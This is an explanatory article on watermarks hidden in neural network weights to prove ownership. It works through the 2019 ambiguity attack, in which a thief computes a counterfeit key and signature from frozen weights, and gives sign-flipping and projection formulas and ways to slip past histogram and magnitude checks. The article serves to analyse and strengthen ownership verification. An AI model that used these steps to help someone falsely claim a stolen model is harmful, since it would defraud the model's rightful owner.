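# Forged signatures for watermarks embedded in neural network weights

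## How an owner hides a signature in a network's weights

A watermark is a mark that a developer puts into a neural network to show where any copies came from. Some watermarks are in the network's weights, the numbers that training produces. The owner picks a string of bits, the signature, and a secret array of numbers, the key, then trains the network so that applying the key to the finished weights gives the signature. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues published the first such scheme in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Two years later, Lixin Fan, Kam Woh Ng and Chee Seng Chan showed that someone with a copy can pass the same ownership test as the owner by computing a different key that gives a different signature from the unchanged weights.

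The test is meant to settle disputes over who trained a network. Suppose Alice trains a network and Bob obtains its weights, builds a product on them and says he trained the network himself. A third person, the verifier, has to decide whose it is. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which proposes a way to protect image generators, uses the same three parties. Its thief gets the model by reverse engineering or through an insider, and its verifier is a copyright judge or a court. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes two real leaks. LLaMA, a language model that Meta released only to approved researchers, appeared on BitTorrent within days, and Mistral blamed a leak of its own on an employee of an early customer.

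A network's weights are worth stealing because they are expensive to train. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at around $40 million. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the 2017 paper, argues that the competitive advantage lies more in the weights than in the architecture, since two firms can train the same published design on different data and get very different networks. It leaves open whether copyright law covers a trained model.

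To check a watermark in the weights, the verifier must be able to read them. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, call this white-box extraction. In black-box extraction, the verifier can only send inputs to the model and look at its outputs. If Bob keeps the network on a server and sells access to it, the verifier sees only those outputs. *VertMark* (2026), which presents a watermark for specialised language models, treats this as the usual case and white-box methods as hard to apply in practice. Nagai and colleagues concede that their scheme cannot detect abuse when the model is served this way. Liu and colleagues see less of a problem, because a court can order the defendant in a commercial copyright dispute to disclose the weights. The rest of the argument assumes that the verifier can read the weights.

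### Weights, loss and regularizer

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the adjustable numbers in it. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each class. Training begins with random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the correct labels on a set of training images. The training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The weights are then fixed, and anyone who copies them and the network's layout has copied the network.

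Developers often add a second term to the loss, called a regularizer, which depends only on the weights and not on whether the network labels images correctly. The most common regularizer is the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small and makes the network less likely to memorise its training images. To embed a signature, Uchida and colleagues used a regularizer that is small when applying the owner's key to the weights yields the owner's signature.

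### Reading and writing the bits

The owner hides the signature in one convolutional layer, which is a set of filters. Each filter is a small block of weights that slides across the image, or across the previous layer's output, and picks up local patterns. A layer with L filters, each S positions wide, S high and D deep, has S × S × D × L weights.

The owner first averages the weights over the L filters, because their order is arbitrary. Bob could shuffle the filters and rearrange the next layer to match without changing what the network computes. That would destroy a signature that depended on the order, but it leaves the average unchanged. The owner then writes the averages as a vector w of length M = S × S × D. In the main experiment, S was 3 and D and L were both 64, so 36,864 weights became 576 averages.

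The key is a matrix X with T rows, one for each bit of the signature, and M columns. To read bit j, the verifier multiplies the entries of row j by the entries of w, adds up the products, and looks at the sign:

b_j = s(Σ_i X_ji w_i), where s(x) = 1 if x ≥ 0 and s(x) = 0 otherwise.

The decoder reads the signature with one matrix multiplication. With T = 256 and M = 576, the key X holds 147,456 numbers. Nagai and colleagues add that the owner should keep both X and the choice of layer secret.

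Writing the bits needs a smoother function than s, because a step from 0 to 1 gives the training program no hint of which way to move a weight. So the embedding uses the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which climbs gradually from 0 to 1 and passes ½ at x = 0. With y_j = σ(Σ_i X_ji w_i), the embedding loss is the binary cross-entropy between the wanted bits and the readings:

E_R(w) = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)].

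Each term is near zero when y_j is close to the wanted bit and grows as y_j moves towards the wrong one. Training then minimises the total

E(w) = E_0(w) + λ E_R(w),

in which E_0 is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the weight of the signature against the task. Uchida and colleagues used λ = 0.01.

In a toy example with three averages and one bit, let w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), let the key's row be (1, 2, −1), and suppose Alice wants to embed a 1. The sum is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.4, which reads as 0. The slope of E_R with respect to w_i is (y − b) X_i, so the program moves w along the key's row. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring E_0, the first step moves w to about (0.26, 0.02, 0.34) and the sum to −0.04. The second step raises the sum to about +0.27, which reads as 1. In a real network, the classification loss also changes these weights at the same time, so the result is a compromise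 between the two losses.

Alice draws the key X once, before training, and keeps it fixed while training adjusts the weights w to fit it. In an ordinary one-layer classifier with the same formula, training would adjust X instead and w would be fixed.

In tests by Uchida and colleagues, editing the weights of a finished network directly either left errors in the signature or made the network less accurate. They minimised the embedding loss, multiplied by a factor λ, plus a penalty for moving away from the original weights. With λ = 1, 32.4% of the bits were wrong. With λ = 10, every bit was right, but the test error, the share of unseen images that the network misclassifies, rose from 8.04% to 10.57%. Embedding the signature during training avoids this problem. They suggest this is because large networks have far more weights than the task requires, so many settings of the weights do about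 equally well, and the regularizer only has to steer training towards one that also carries the signature. An owner can also add a signature to a network already in use by training it further with the regularizer, and can give each customer a copy with a different signature.

### Three kinds of key

Any matrix of the right size can serve as X, but some choices damage the network or reveal the watermark. Uchida and colleagues compared three types. In the direct key, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each bit is given by the sign of one average. In the difference key, each row has one 1, one −1, and zeros elsewhere, so each bit records which of two averages is larger. In the random key, every entry is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, so each bit depends on all the averages.

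The host was a wide residual network, an image classifier with shortcut connections between its layers. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 held back for testing. Training ran for 200 passes over the data. The 256-bit signature went into a layer of the conv 2 group, the one with 576 averages.

| Key | Each row contains | Test error | Embedding loss E_R |
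|---|---|---|---|
| No signature | – | 8.04% | – |
| Direct | one 1 | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| Difference | one 1 and one −1 | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Random | 576 normal draws | 7.97% | 0.000476 |

The random key performed best, mainly on embedding loss, which was more than a hundred times lower than for either of the other keys. The test errors are weaker evidence because they differ so little. On 10,000 images, the gap between 8.04% without a signature and 7.97% with the random key is seven images, too few to suggest that a signature improves a classifier. Even the difference key added only 33 errors.

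Suppose that one bit needs its sum to rise by 5. Under the direct key, a single average has to rise by 5, which is enormous for a weight. Under a random key, the change can be spread over all 576 averages, so each has to move by only about 0.01. The rows of a random key are also nearly at right angles to one another, as Li and colleagues point out, so moving w along one row hardly affects the bits that belong to the others. In the layer itself, the direct key made many weights large and gave their distribution a second peak near 2, which anyone who plotted a histogram would notice. With the random key, the distribution looked much as it did without a signature.

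In the experiment by Uchida and colleagues, the signature was always 256 ones. With a random key, this choice makes no difference, because reversing the signs in a row of the key changes the wanted bit from 1 to 0 and leaves the row just as random. When they applied a key to a network that had no signature in it, 53.1% of the bits came out wrong, about what coin tosses would give.

A layer can hold only a limited number of signature bits. Nagai and colleagues could embed 1,024 bits in the conv 2 layer without a reading error, but 28% of the bits were wrong when they embedded 2,048. The 2017 paper advises keeping the signature shorter than w.

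### Attempts to remove the signature

Robustness was tested most closely of the requirements that Uchida and colleagues set for a watermark. In a removal attack, Bob knows or suspects that the network he took carries a signature, and he changes the weights to try to destroy it while keeping the network accurate.

Fine-tuning, the most obvious threat to a signature, means training a finished network further, usually on new data, to adapt it to another job. Many honest users do it too. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits and then trained the network again without the regularizer that had embedded them. Every bit survived in both of the cases below, although the embedding loss rose. It rose from 0.000476 to 0.000866 when both rounds of training used CIFAR-10, and from 0.00596 to 0.0156 when the first round used Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, and the second used CIFAR-10.

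In pruning, the user sets the smallest weights to zero to save memory and computation. Uchida and colleagues pruned only the marked layer. The signature was still perfect with 65% of the layer's weights zeroed, and 2 of its 256 bits were wrong with 80% zeroed. Removing the smallest weights first does little harm to the signature because they contribute least to the sums in the decoder. For comparison, they cite pruning rates of 16% to 65% for the convolutional layers of AlexNet and 42% to 78% for those of VGGNet, two well-known image classifiers. Their pruning test did not measure accuracy, but Li and colleagues report that zeroing a random 10% of the conv 2 layer raised the test error from 7.97% to 10.23% and caused no bit errors. Bob therefore ruins the network before he ruins the signature, and *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*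 (2023) reaches the same conclusion about pruning attacks on white-box watermarks in general.

These results have held up fairly well. Yao and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 scheme for AlexNet and for ResNet-18, another image classifier, and fine-tuned the marked networks on new tasks for 100 passes. The detection rate, the share of signature bits that the decoder reads correctly, stayed between 92% and 100%. They weakened the signature more, but also lost accuracy, when they froze everything except the marked layer and the final classifier. On ResNet-18, moving from CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) to CIFAR-10, detection fell to 85.9%, a little under the 88.28% that they require in their own scheme, and accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 93.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the opposite direction, detection fell to 70.3% and accuracy dropped from 72.5% to 50.0%.

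Two other attacks did erase the signature. One was distillation, in which Bob trains a fresh network to imitate the outputs of Alice's. Nagai and colleagues found 54% of the signature's bits wrong in the copy, which had a test error of 8.40%, compared with 8.05% for the original. The copy starts from random weights, so there is no reason for the signature to carry over. Nagai and colleagues doubted that the attack matters much in practice, because Bob needs data very similar to Alice's.

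The other is overwriting, in which Bob uses his own key to embed his own signature in the same layer. A second 256-bit signature in conv 2 spoiled 30.9% of the original bits, and one of 1,024 bits spoiled 51.1%, which is total loss. In conv 4, a deeper layer with 2,304 averages, a second 256-bit signature spoiled only 0.4%. These figures assume that Bob knows which layer to attack. If he fails to erase the first signature, the network carries both. Yao and colleagues explain that Alice still wins because she can show the verifier a version that contains only her signature, while Bob has no version that contains only his. This argument works because Bob had to change the network to add his signature, which leaves two different models to compare.

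### What the verifier sees

At the hearing, Alice tells the verifier which layer to check and hands over X and b. The verifier averages that layer of Bob's network over its filters to get w, multiplies w by X, takes the signs and counts how many match b. Suppose all 256 match. If the rows of X are drawn from a normal distribution independently of w and of each other, each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. An unrelated key would therefore produce the whole signature with probability 1 in 2^256, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the match.

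That calculation is valid only if the key was independent of the finished weights, or came first and shaped them. The file doesn't show whether either is true, and the multiplication gives the same result whether the key was made before or after the weights. The decoder returns 256 bits for any network and any matrix of the right size. The instructions in yu4u's *dnn-watermark*, the code repository for the 2017 paper, include a run on a network without a signature and label that extraction "meaningless". Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), who present *MeMark*, a watermark for networks whose units communicate in pulses, warn that a correct response cannot by itself prove ownership, because it does not establish when the claimant created the evidence.

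## How the 2019 attack computes a counterfeit signature

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) exploited this gap in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*. They embedded a signature in a network by the method of Uchida and colleagues, then searched for a second key and signature. This is an ambiguity attack because it gives the verifier a second valid claim, so the test no longer singles out the owner. It is also a frozen-weight forgery because it leaves every weight unchanged. The resulting key and signature are a counterfeit pair.

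### The steps

Bob starts with a copy of Alice's network and does the following.

1. He picks a layer, averages its weights over the filters and gets the vector w. From here on, w is a constant.
2. He chooses the signature b′ that he wants to find. With 256 bits he has room for 32 letters, so b′ could be the name of his company.
3. He fills a key X′ with random numbers. About half the bits already come out right by luck.
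4. He computes the embedding loss for X′ and b′ and moves the entries of X′ a little in the direction that lowers it.
5. He repeats step 4 until every bit reads correctly.

The loss is the one that Alice used to embed her signature, with X′ and b′ in place of X and b.

Bob holds w fixed and trains X′, the reverse of what Alice did. If y′_j is the sigmoid of the sum for row j, the derivative of the loss with respect to the key entry X′_ji is (y′_j − b′_j) w_i, so each update adds a multiple of w to a row of the key.

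In the toy example with three averages, Alice's training ended with w at about (0.31, 0.12, 0.29), and her row (1, 2, −1) gives a 1. Suppose Bob wants a 0 and randomly draws the row (1, −1, 1). His sum is 0.31 − 0.12 + 0.29 = 0.48, which gives a 1. With a step size of 5, one update changes his row to about (0.04, −1.37, 0.10) and the sum to −0.12, which gives a 0. Alice's row still gives a 1 because w has not changed.

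Bob can use such a large step because he adjusts the key only to produce the forged signature. When Alice embedded her signature, all 256 bits had to share the same 576 averages, which the classification loss was also changing. Bob has a separate row of 576 numbers for each bit and no second loss. Because the decoder is linear, he could even compute a suitable key from a formula, without a search.

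Fan and colleagues describe the procedure only briefly, and their sentence about what the forger minimises is loosely worded. Their general proof is clearer. It leaves the weights unchanged and treats the key and the signature as the unknowns, though they confusingly also use "signature" for the key and the bit string together. In Yao and colleagues' clearer account of the attack, the forger first picks a counterfeit signature at random, then minimises the embedding loss over the key alone with the model frozen. Yao and colleagues repeated the attack in 2025 with the same perfect result.

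Anyone who wants to repeat the forgery will probably have to write the program from these descriptions, though it takes only a few lines in any machine-learning library. Fan, Ng and Chan released code in September 2019, but its instructions mention no script for this forgery. They list scripts for three attacks on passports, the remedy that the paper proposes.

### What Bob needs

Bob needs the weights, a layer to read from and the decoding rule. He doesn't need Alice's key, her signature or any training images, because the loss depends only on w, X′ and b′. Yao and colleagues allow their adversary the original training data, but the forgery doesn't use it.

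The weights are the hardest to get of everything the attack requires, and this dispute assumes Bob has them. Someone who can only query the model over the internet cannot run the attack. If the owner has published the model, Bob doesn't have to steal anything. Riaño and colleagues include this case in their threat model, where a dishonest claimant inspects a published network and then says it is his.

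Keeping the layer secret, as Nagai and colleagues recommend, makes Alice's signature harder to overwrite but does little against forgery. In the original test, each claimant tells the verifier which layer to check, so Bob can name any layer. If the verifier requires both claims to concern the same layer, Bob learns which one it is as soon as Alice makes her claim.

Bob also needs to know the decoding rule. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer observed that an ambiguity attack is hard for a forger who doesn't know how verification works, and that this is true of every watermarking method. That is a fair point, but Alice can't rely on Bob's ignorance for long. Uchida and colleagues published their decoder in a paper with public code, and a verifier who refused to tell the defendant how the test works would have trouble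 defending the verdict. Even if Bob first heard the rule at the hearing, he could produce a counterfeit within minutes.

### How well the forgery worked, and how fast

Fan and colleagues used 256-bit signatures. The counterfeit had a detection rate of 100%, the same as the genuine signature. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.07% whichever signature the verifier read, because reading a signature does not change the network. Fan and colleagues also forged trigger images, the secret test inputs that some other watermarks rely on, in a similar way.

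The false-positive probability is the chance that a key chosen without looking at the weights would match. A verifier gets the same value, 1 in 2^256, for both claimants, but it is not evidence for Bob's claim because he looked at the weights when choosing his key.

The search took about 50 iterations and 50 seconds, which Fan and colleagues put at 2.5% of the time needed to train the network. That works out to a training time of about 33 minutes, which fits the paper's other timings. A plain AlexNet took 8.4 seconds for one pass over CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card, or 28 minutes for the full 200 passes. The conference version of the paper gives only an upper limit for the search, 100 rounds of optimisation.

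The forgery probably doesn't need fifty seconds. Each iteration multiplies the key by w and then adjusts the key's entries. For the layer of Uchida and colleagues, with its 576 averages, the key has 147,456 entries, which an ordinary laptop can process in a small fraction of a second. The full second per iteration therefore seems due more to how the program was written than to the amount of computation required.

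The 2.5% figure depends heavily on how small the network was. Forging takes more computation as the signature gets longer and the layer has more averages, while the computation for training grows with the whole network and its data. ResNet-18 took Fan and colleagues 31 seconds per training pass, or 1.7 hours for 200 passes, and 50 seconds of forging would be 0.8% of that. For a language model that trains for weeks, the share would be negligible. This is an extrapolation, because Fan and colleagues ran the attack only on small image classifiers, but the five steps don't depend on what the network does or how many other layers it has.

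### After fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues then fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 network for two other tasks and read both signatures again. The network reached 64.25% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 74.08% on Caltech-101. A plain AlexNet reached similar accuracies after the same transfers (65.53% and 76.33%), so the fine-tuning was substantial. In both cases, the genuine and counterfeit signatures were still 100% intact.

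The counterfeit survives fine-tuning for the same reason the genuine signature does. Fine-tuning shifts each average a little, and a bit flips only if the shifts together move its sum across zero. Sums that start far from zero keep their sign, whoever computed the key. Two transfers from one starting task are limited evidence, and Yao and colleagues saw genuine signatures lose up to 8% of their bits in similar tests, so neither Alice nor Bob can count on always reading every bit correctly.

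These results give no support to the idea that a verifier could settle the dispute by fine-tuning the network and watching which signature fades first. They also mean that Bob can make claims against people other than Alice. If Carol has fine-tuned Alice's network for her own photographs, with Alice's permission, Bob can present the pair he computed from Alice's version and claim Carol's network as well.

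### What the histograms show

Fan and colleagues also used histograms to compare the genuine and counterfeit keys. The entries of the two keys have similar distributions, so a verifier who plots Bob's key sees nothing unusual. The values the decoder computes just before thresholding are distributed differently for the two keys, but thresholding removes this difference because it keeps only which side of the threshold each value falls on.

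The keys look alike because the forgery changes each entry only slightly. In a layer with 576 averages, a row of standard normal entries has a geometric length of about 24, the square root of 576. Across random rows, the row's sum with w has a standard deviation equal to the length of w. If the sum is one standard deviation on the wrong side of zero, Bob can bring it to zero by moving the row a distance of 1 along w. Spread over 576 entries, this typically changes each entry by about 0.04, while the entries themselves have a standard deviation of 1. Pushing the sum five standard deviations further, for safety, raises the typical change to about 0.25, which still barely widens the histogram.

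The values before thresholding look more promising for Alice. Uchida and colleagues had already passed these values through the sigmoid and plotted them for networks with and without a signature. In the marked network they lay on the correct side of ½, and in the unmarked network they were distributed so differently that a verifier could easily tell the two apart. Many values stayed close to 1 even after the researchers pruned 95% of the layer's weights, and they suggested using this as a confidence score. So a verifier could check both which side of the threshold each value lies on and how far from it.

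This check is sensible against a key unrelated to the network, but it is much weaker against Bob because his search adjusts those values directly. The embedding loss falls as each value moves towards the bit he wants, so he can make his reading more confident by running more iterations. If the verifier distrusts readings that are too confident, he can stop earlier. The difference in the histograms may reflect little more than when Fan and colleagues stopped.

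A later experiment supports this. Riaño and colleagues tested a score of this sort on their own watermark, which reads bits from the electrical charge of simulated neurons rather than from the weights. They left a small unmarked network unchanged and let the claimant choose which neurons to read and which bits to expect. All 32 bits matched, and the score reached its maximum of 1.000, higher than the genuine keys scored. A verifier who preferred the more confident claim would have picked the forger. The scheme differs from that of Uchida and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues did not test a verifier who looks beyond the thresholded bits. A well-designed check on the underlying values might therefore still catch a careless forger, but it would also have to catch one who knows about the check.

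### Why an intact signature does not help Alice

Bob's attack leaves Alice's signature intact, and she can still read all 256 bits. That would be enough if removal were the only threat. But the test checks whether a claimant's key produces the claimant's signature, and both Alice and Bob pass. Strengthening her watermark with a lower embedding loss or better resistance to pruning would not change this, because her signature can already be read perfectly. Fan and colleagues note that researchers on image watermarks had also argued that a robust watermark does not by itself establish ownership.

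The usual way to settle a dispute between rival signatures is to ask who has a version of the model with only one signature, which is also Yao and colleagues' answer to overwriting. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to a watermark tested on Llama3-8B and two smaller language models. It considers one rival who adds a second watermark to the marked model, and another who subtracts his own watermark from the marked model so that he can claim the result as his original. In both cases, the owner's watermark is still detectable in whatever the rival presents, so the dispute goes to the party who can show an unmarked original and a copy with a single watermark.

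Both of these rival attacks alter the weights, and the rule works only if they do. A frozen-weight forgery leaves only one set of weights. Bob's key will extract his signature perfectly even from the file Alice saved on the day training finished, long before he had a copy, because the weights in it are the same. Alice no longer has a version with only her signature in it.

Alice may not have an unmarked original. In their main experiments, Uchida and colleagues embed the signature while training the network from random weights, so no finished network without it exists. If Alice instead added the signature to an existing network by fine-tuning, she can show the verifier the earlier version, from which her key extracts roughly random bits. That would help her, since Bob should not have that version, but she could have shown it without any watermark. The same is true of training logs or the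 original data.

Bob doesn't have to persuade the verifier that he trained the network. If Alice has the burden of proof, he may be able to keep using the network as long as his claim is as good as hers.

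## Why a linear decoder makes forgery cheap

Fan and colleagues give two reasons why their attack is fast. The weights stay fixed, so the classification loss is constant and drops out of the search, and the search adjusts far fewer numbers than the network has weights. The first reason is sound, but the second explains little. In the layer that Uchida and colleagues marked, the key has 147,456 entries, four times as many as the layer has weights, and the extra entries make Bob's job easier. The way the decoder combines the key with the weights explains the speed better. The steps below derive this from the decoder's formula, not from measurements.

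### Half of all random rows already work

The decoder reads bit j from the sign of the projection x_j · w, where x_j is row j of the key. To compute the projection, it multiplies each entry in the row by the matching average in w and adds the products. After training, w is a fixed list of 576 numbers, and Bob can choose the row.

Each possible row is a point in a space of 576 dimensions. The rows for which x · w = 0 form a 575-dimensional hyperplane through the origin, at right angles to w, which cuts the space in half. Every row on the side w points towards gives a 1, so Bob can choose any of them if he wants a 1. Every row on the other side gives a 0.

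A row of independent standard normal draws is as likely to be x as −x, and those two rows lie on opposite sides of the plane. So half of all random rows give the bit Bob wants. If a row gives the wrong bit, he reverses the sign of every entry in it, which reverses the sign of the projection. To forge a 256-bit signature without any search, he draws a random key, multiplies it by w once, and reverses the signs in the rows that gave the wrong bit, about 128 of them.

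The argument fails only if w is zero. Every projection would then be 0, which the decoder maps to 1, so Bob could claim only a string of ones. This would require all of a trained layer's averages to be exactly zero, which is unrealistic.

Bob can also choose each row independently, because each bit depends only on its own row. He can choose 256 × 576 = 147,456 numbers to meet 256 conditions, whereas Alice could choose only 576.

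This is why the length of the signature matters to Alice but not to Bob. In tests by Uchida and colleagues on the conv 2 layer, the embedding loss was more than a thousand times higher with 2,048 bits than with 256. If the rows are random, the chance that some w meets every condition is about even when there are twice as many bits as averages, and almost zero when there are many more bits than that. With 576 averages, the chance is about even at 1,152 bits. This fits the results of Nagai and colleagues, who embedded 1,024 bits in this layer without an error but could not do so with 2,048.

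Bob has no such limit, since each extra bit has its own row. He could read a perfect 10,000-bit signature out of the same 576 averages. That would be a mistake, because a verifier could work out that nobody could have embedded a signature that long.

In *FedSOV*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2023) published a similar short proof about FedIPR, a watermark for federated learning, in which several parties train one model without sharing their data. They require each projection to equal exactly 1 or −1, which is more than a forger needs. Each bit then gives one equation with as many unknowns as there are marked weights, so there are infinitely many solutions. A forger can choose all the unknowns but one and solve for the last.

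They seem to have done just that in their example with four weights and four bits, since three entries in each row are round numbers and the first has five decimal places. The printed matrix works only if each row belongs to one bit. Multiplying it in the order the theorem gives produces the opposite of every wanted bit. Flipping all the signs would fix this.

### An example with four averages

Suppose the layer has four averages, w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4), and Bob wants the bits 1, 0, 1. He draws three rows at random.

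| Wanted bit | Row drawn | Projection | Bit read | Row submitted | New projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, −1, −1) | −0.4 | 0 | (−1, −2, 1, 1) | 0.4 |
| 0 | (1, −1, 0, −1) | 0.3 | 1 | (−1, 1, 0, 1) | −0.3 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 1 | (2, 1, 1, −1) | 0.5 |

The third row was right by luck. Bob flips the first two, and all three bits match.

He may also want a projection further from zero, so that the bit survives later changes to the weights. To bring the projection of a row x to a target t, he adds a multiple of w:

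x′ = x + ((t − x · w) / (w · w)) w.

The dot product w · w is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.46. To raise the first projection from 0.4 to 5, Bob has to add 4.6, which is ten times 0.46. So he adds 10w = (5, −2, 1, 4) to (−1, −2, 1, 1) and gets (4, −4, 2, 5). The new projection is 2 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 2 = 5.

No smaller change to the row would bring the projection to 5, because only movement along w affects it. Bob could also reach 5 by multiplying the row by 12.5, but that would give (−12.5, −25, 12.5, 12.5), which looks nothing like a row of standard normal draws.

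### What the search does to the key

Fan and colleagues used gradient descent instead of this formula. Its updates also move each row along w, for the following reason.

Let z_j = x_j · w be the projection for row j and y_j = σ(z_j) the sigmoid of it. The part of the loss that belongs to bit j is −[b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]. Its derivative with respect to y_j is (y_j − b_j) / (y_j(1 − y_j)). The derivative of the sigmoid is y_j(1 − y_j), which cancels the denominator, so the derivative with respect to z_j is y_j − b_j. Finally, z_j changes with the row at the rate w. Multiplying these together gives

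gradient for row j = (y_j − b_j) w.

Because w never changes, the row after any number of steps is its random starting point plus a multiple of w. The search over 147,456 numbers therefore reduces to 256 separate searches for one number each, and the formula gives each number directly.

The search is also slower than the formula. If Bob starts with the first row of the example before the flip, where the projection is −0.4, and uses a step size of 1, the first step moves the projection to about −0.12. The second moves it to about 0.12, which already gives the right bit. The projection is about 3 after 50 steps and takes about 330 steps to reach 5, because the steps shrink as y_j approaches 1. The formula reaches 5 in one step. The 50 iterations of the 2019 attack therefore approximated a calculation that Bob could have done exactly.

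Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, rescales the step for each entry separately, so it moves a row roughly along the signs of w instead of along w. The projection still moves the right way, because the change to each entry pushes it that way.

The entries of the counterfeit key look ordinary because the search changes each row along only one direction out of 576 and leaves the orthogonal components as Bob drew them.

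If Bob only flips the signs of rows, he hides the forgery even better, because every entry keeps its absolute value. If the signature he wants is also a string of uniformly random bits, each row is equally likely to end up as x or −x, so the forged key has exactly the same distribution as an honest random key. No test of the key alone could then tell the two apart, however many rows the key has.

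### Could the size of the projections expose him?

A verifier who also has the weights can look at the projections before thresholding, which differed between the two keys in the 2019 experiment. A genuine signature should have few projections near zero, since training pushed them away from it. In a key that Bob has only flipped, about 8% of the projections (some 20 of the 256) lie within a tenth of the length of w from zero, so a verifier who checks for projections near zero would catch him.

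Bob has his own reason to avoid weak projections, because fine-tuning can change their signs. If fine-tuning rotates w by 10 degrees, a flipped row has a 10 in 180 chance of ending up on the wrong side of the plane, so he would lose about 5.6% of his bits. Honest owners face the same problem, so *LineageMark* (2026), a scheme for tracing who contributed to a model as successive developers modify it, pushes each projection past a set margin.

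The formula lets Bob do the same without changing the network. He can set all 256 projections to any values, including a list copied from a small network that he marked honestly.

However, Bob's forgery can be detected if he makes his projections too large. A 256 × 576 matrix of standard normal draws can stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 40, the sum of the square roots of 256 and 576. So if Alice drew her key at random before training, the root-mean-square size of her projections can't exceed about 2.5 times the length of w, whatever training did to the weights. If Bob made each of his projections five times the length of w, the verifier could tell that his key was not a plain random draw, even though a histogram of its entries would look almost normal.

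A verifier should therefore check the projections against both a lower and an upper limit, since this takes almost no extra computation. The check would catch a forger who only flips rows and one who runs the search for too long. It does little against a forger who knows the limits, because he can choose values between them.

### Signatures in networks that nobody marked

Bob's steps work whether or not Alice embedded a watermark. They use only w and the signature he wants, and w could come from a network without a watermark, an untrained network with random weights, or a list of 576 random numbers. In the example, no one could tell from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4) alone whether it was trained to carry a signature.

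When Uchida and colleagues tried a key on an unmarked network, 136 of the 256 bits were wrong. Reversing the signs in the key's rows for those 136 bits would have let them extract a perfect signature from the same network.

Bob can do even less work if he doesn't mind what the signature is. Li, Tondi and Barni (2020) point out in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* that this sort of watermark can be extracted without knowing the message. This helps an owner trace leaks, but it also lets Bob draw a random key, read whatever 256 bits come out and announce them as his signature. The match is perfect, and he has changed neither the weights nor the key. The bits would be gibberish, but an honest owner may also choose a random string.

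So a match is evidence only if the claimant fixed both the key and the signature without looking at the weights.

| What Bob fixed before he saw the weights | How he can still get a match | Chance that all 256 bits match |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Draw a key and announce the bits it reads | Certain |
| The key only | Announce the bits it reads | Certain |
| The signature only | Flip the rows that read wrongly | Certain |
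| Both | He has nothing left to adjust | 1 in 2^256 |

The last row assumes a random key and a network that Bob did not mark. The number 2^256 is a little over 10^77.

Alice's 256 correct bits are no better evidence than Bob's unless she can show that her key and signature came first.

To forge a signature, Bob needs only one yes-or-no choice per row, whether to flip its sign, but he needs that choice in every row. The 256 choices turn one random matrix into 2^256 possible keys, exactly one of which gives the signature he wants. If he instead had to pick from a list of N pairs written down before he saw the weights, his chance of a full match would be at most N in 2^256, or about 1 in 10^71 for a million pairs. Letting him choose among a hundred layers afterward would raise that chance a hundredfold, which would still leave it negligible. A verifier can therefore allow Bob these limited choices,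 but not a free choice of sign in each row.

### The free key and the linear decoder play different parts

Forgery is possible in the 2017 scheme because Bob may submit any key he likes. It takes almost no computation because the decoder is linear up to the final thresholding, so each bit depends only on which side of one plane the weights lie.

In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, forgery worked perfectly on the 2017 scheme, but forged pairs had detection rates of only 48.56% on CIFAR-10 and 49.41% on CIFAR-100 when tested on their own scheme. That is no better than guessing, even though their scheme also multiplies averaged weights by a key matrix and thresholds the result. Their scheme requires the signature to be a hash of the key, which means it is computed by a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the output. If Bob flips one row of the key to correct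 one bit, the hash changes and he has to match a new signature.

This security test is weaker than it looks, because Yao and colleagues tried ten random forgeries rather than an optimised attack on their scheme. Random forgeries get about half the bits right against any scheme of this kind. But the results fit the argument that a linear decoder is not enough to let Bob forge a signature if he can't choose the key and signature freely.

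The distinction matters for *LineageMark*, a recent scheme that also reads each bit from the sign of a projection, but uses a contributor's key to select which weights enter the sum. The plane argument applies to the projection once the weights are selected. Whether a forger could use it depends on how freely the verifier lets them choose the key and the bits.

### Simpler keys and deeper decoders

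A verifier might limit Bob by accepting only the direct or difference keys that Uchida and colleagues compared with the random one. Bob could no longer flip the sign of a row in a direct key, because its single nonzero entry has to be 1. He would instead pick an average with the right sign for each bit, positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. In the example with four averages, the rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) give 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, which read as 1, 0, 1. The forgery would fail only if the layer had too few averages of one sign.

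A difference key is even easier to forge. Bob picks any two unequal averages. To get a bit of 1, he puts the 1 on the larger average and the −1 on the smaller, and to get a bit of 0, he swaps them. A layer with 576 averages allows 331,200 such rows. Bob can forge either type of key by looking up and comparing numbers, without gradient descent.

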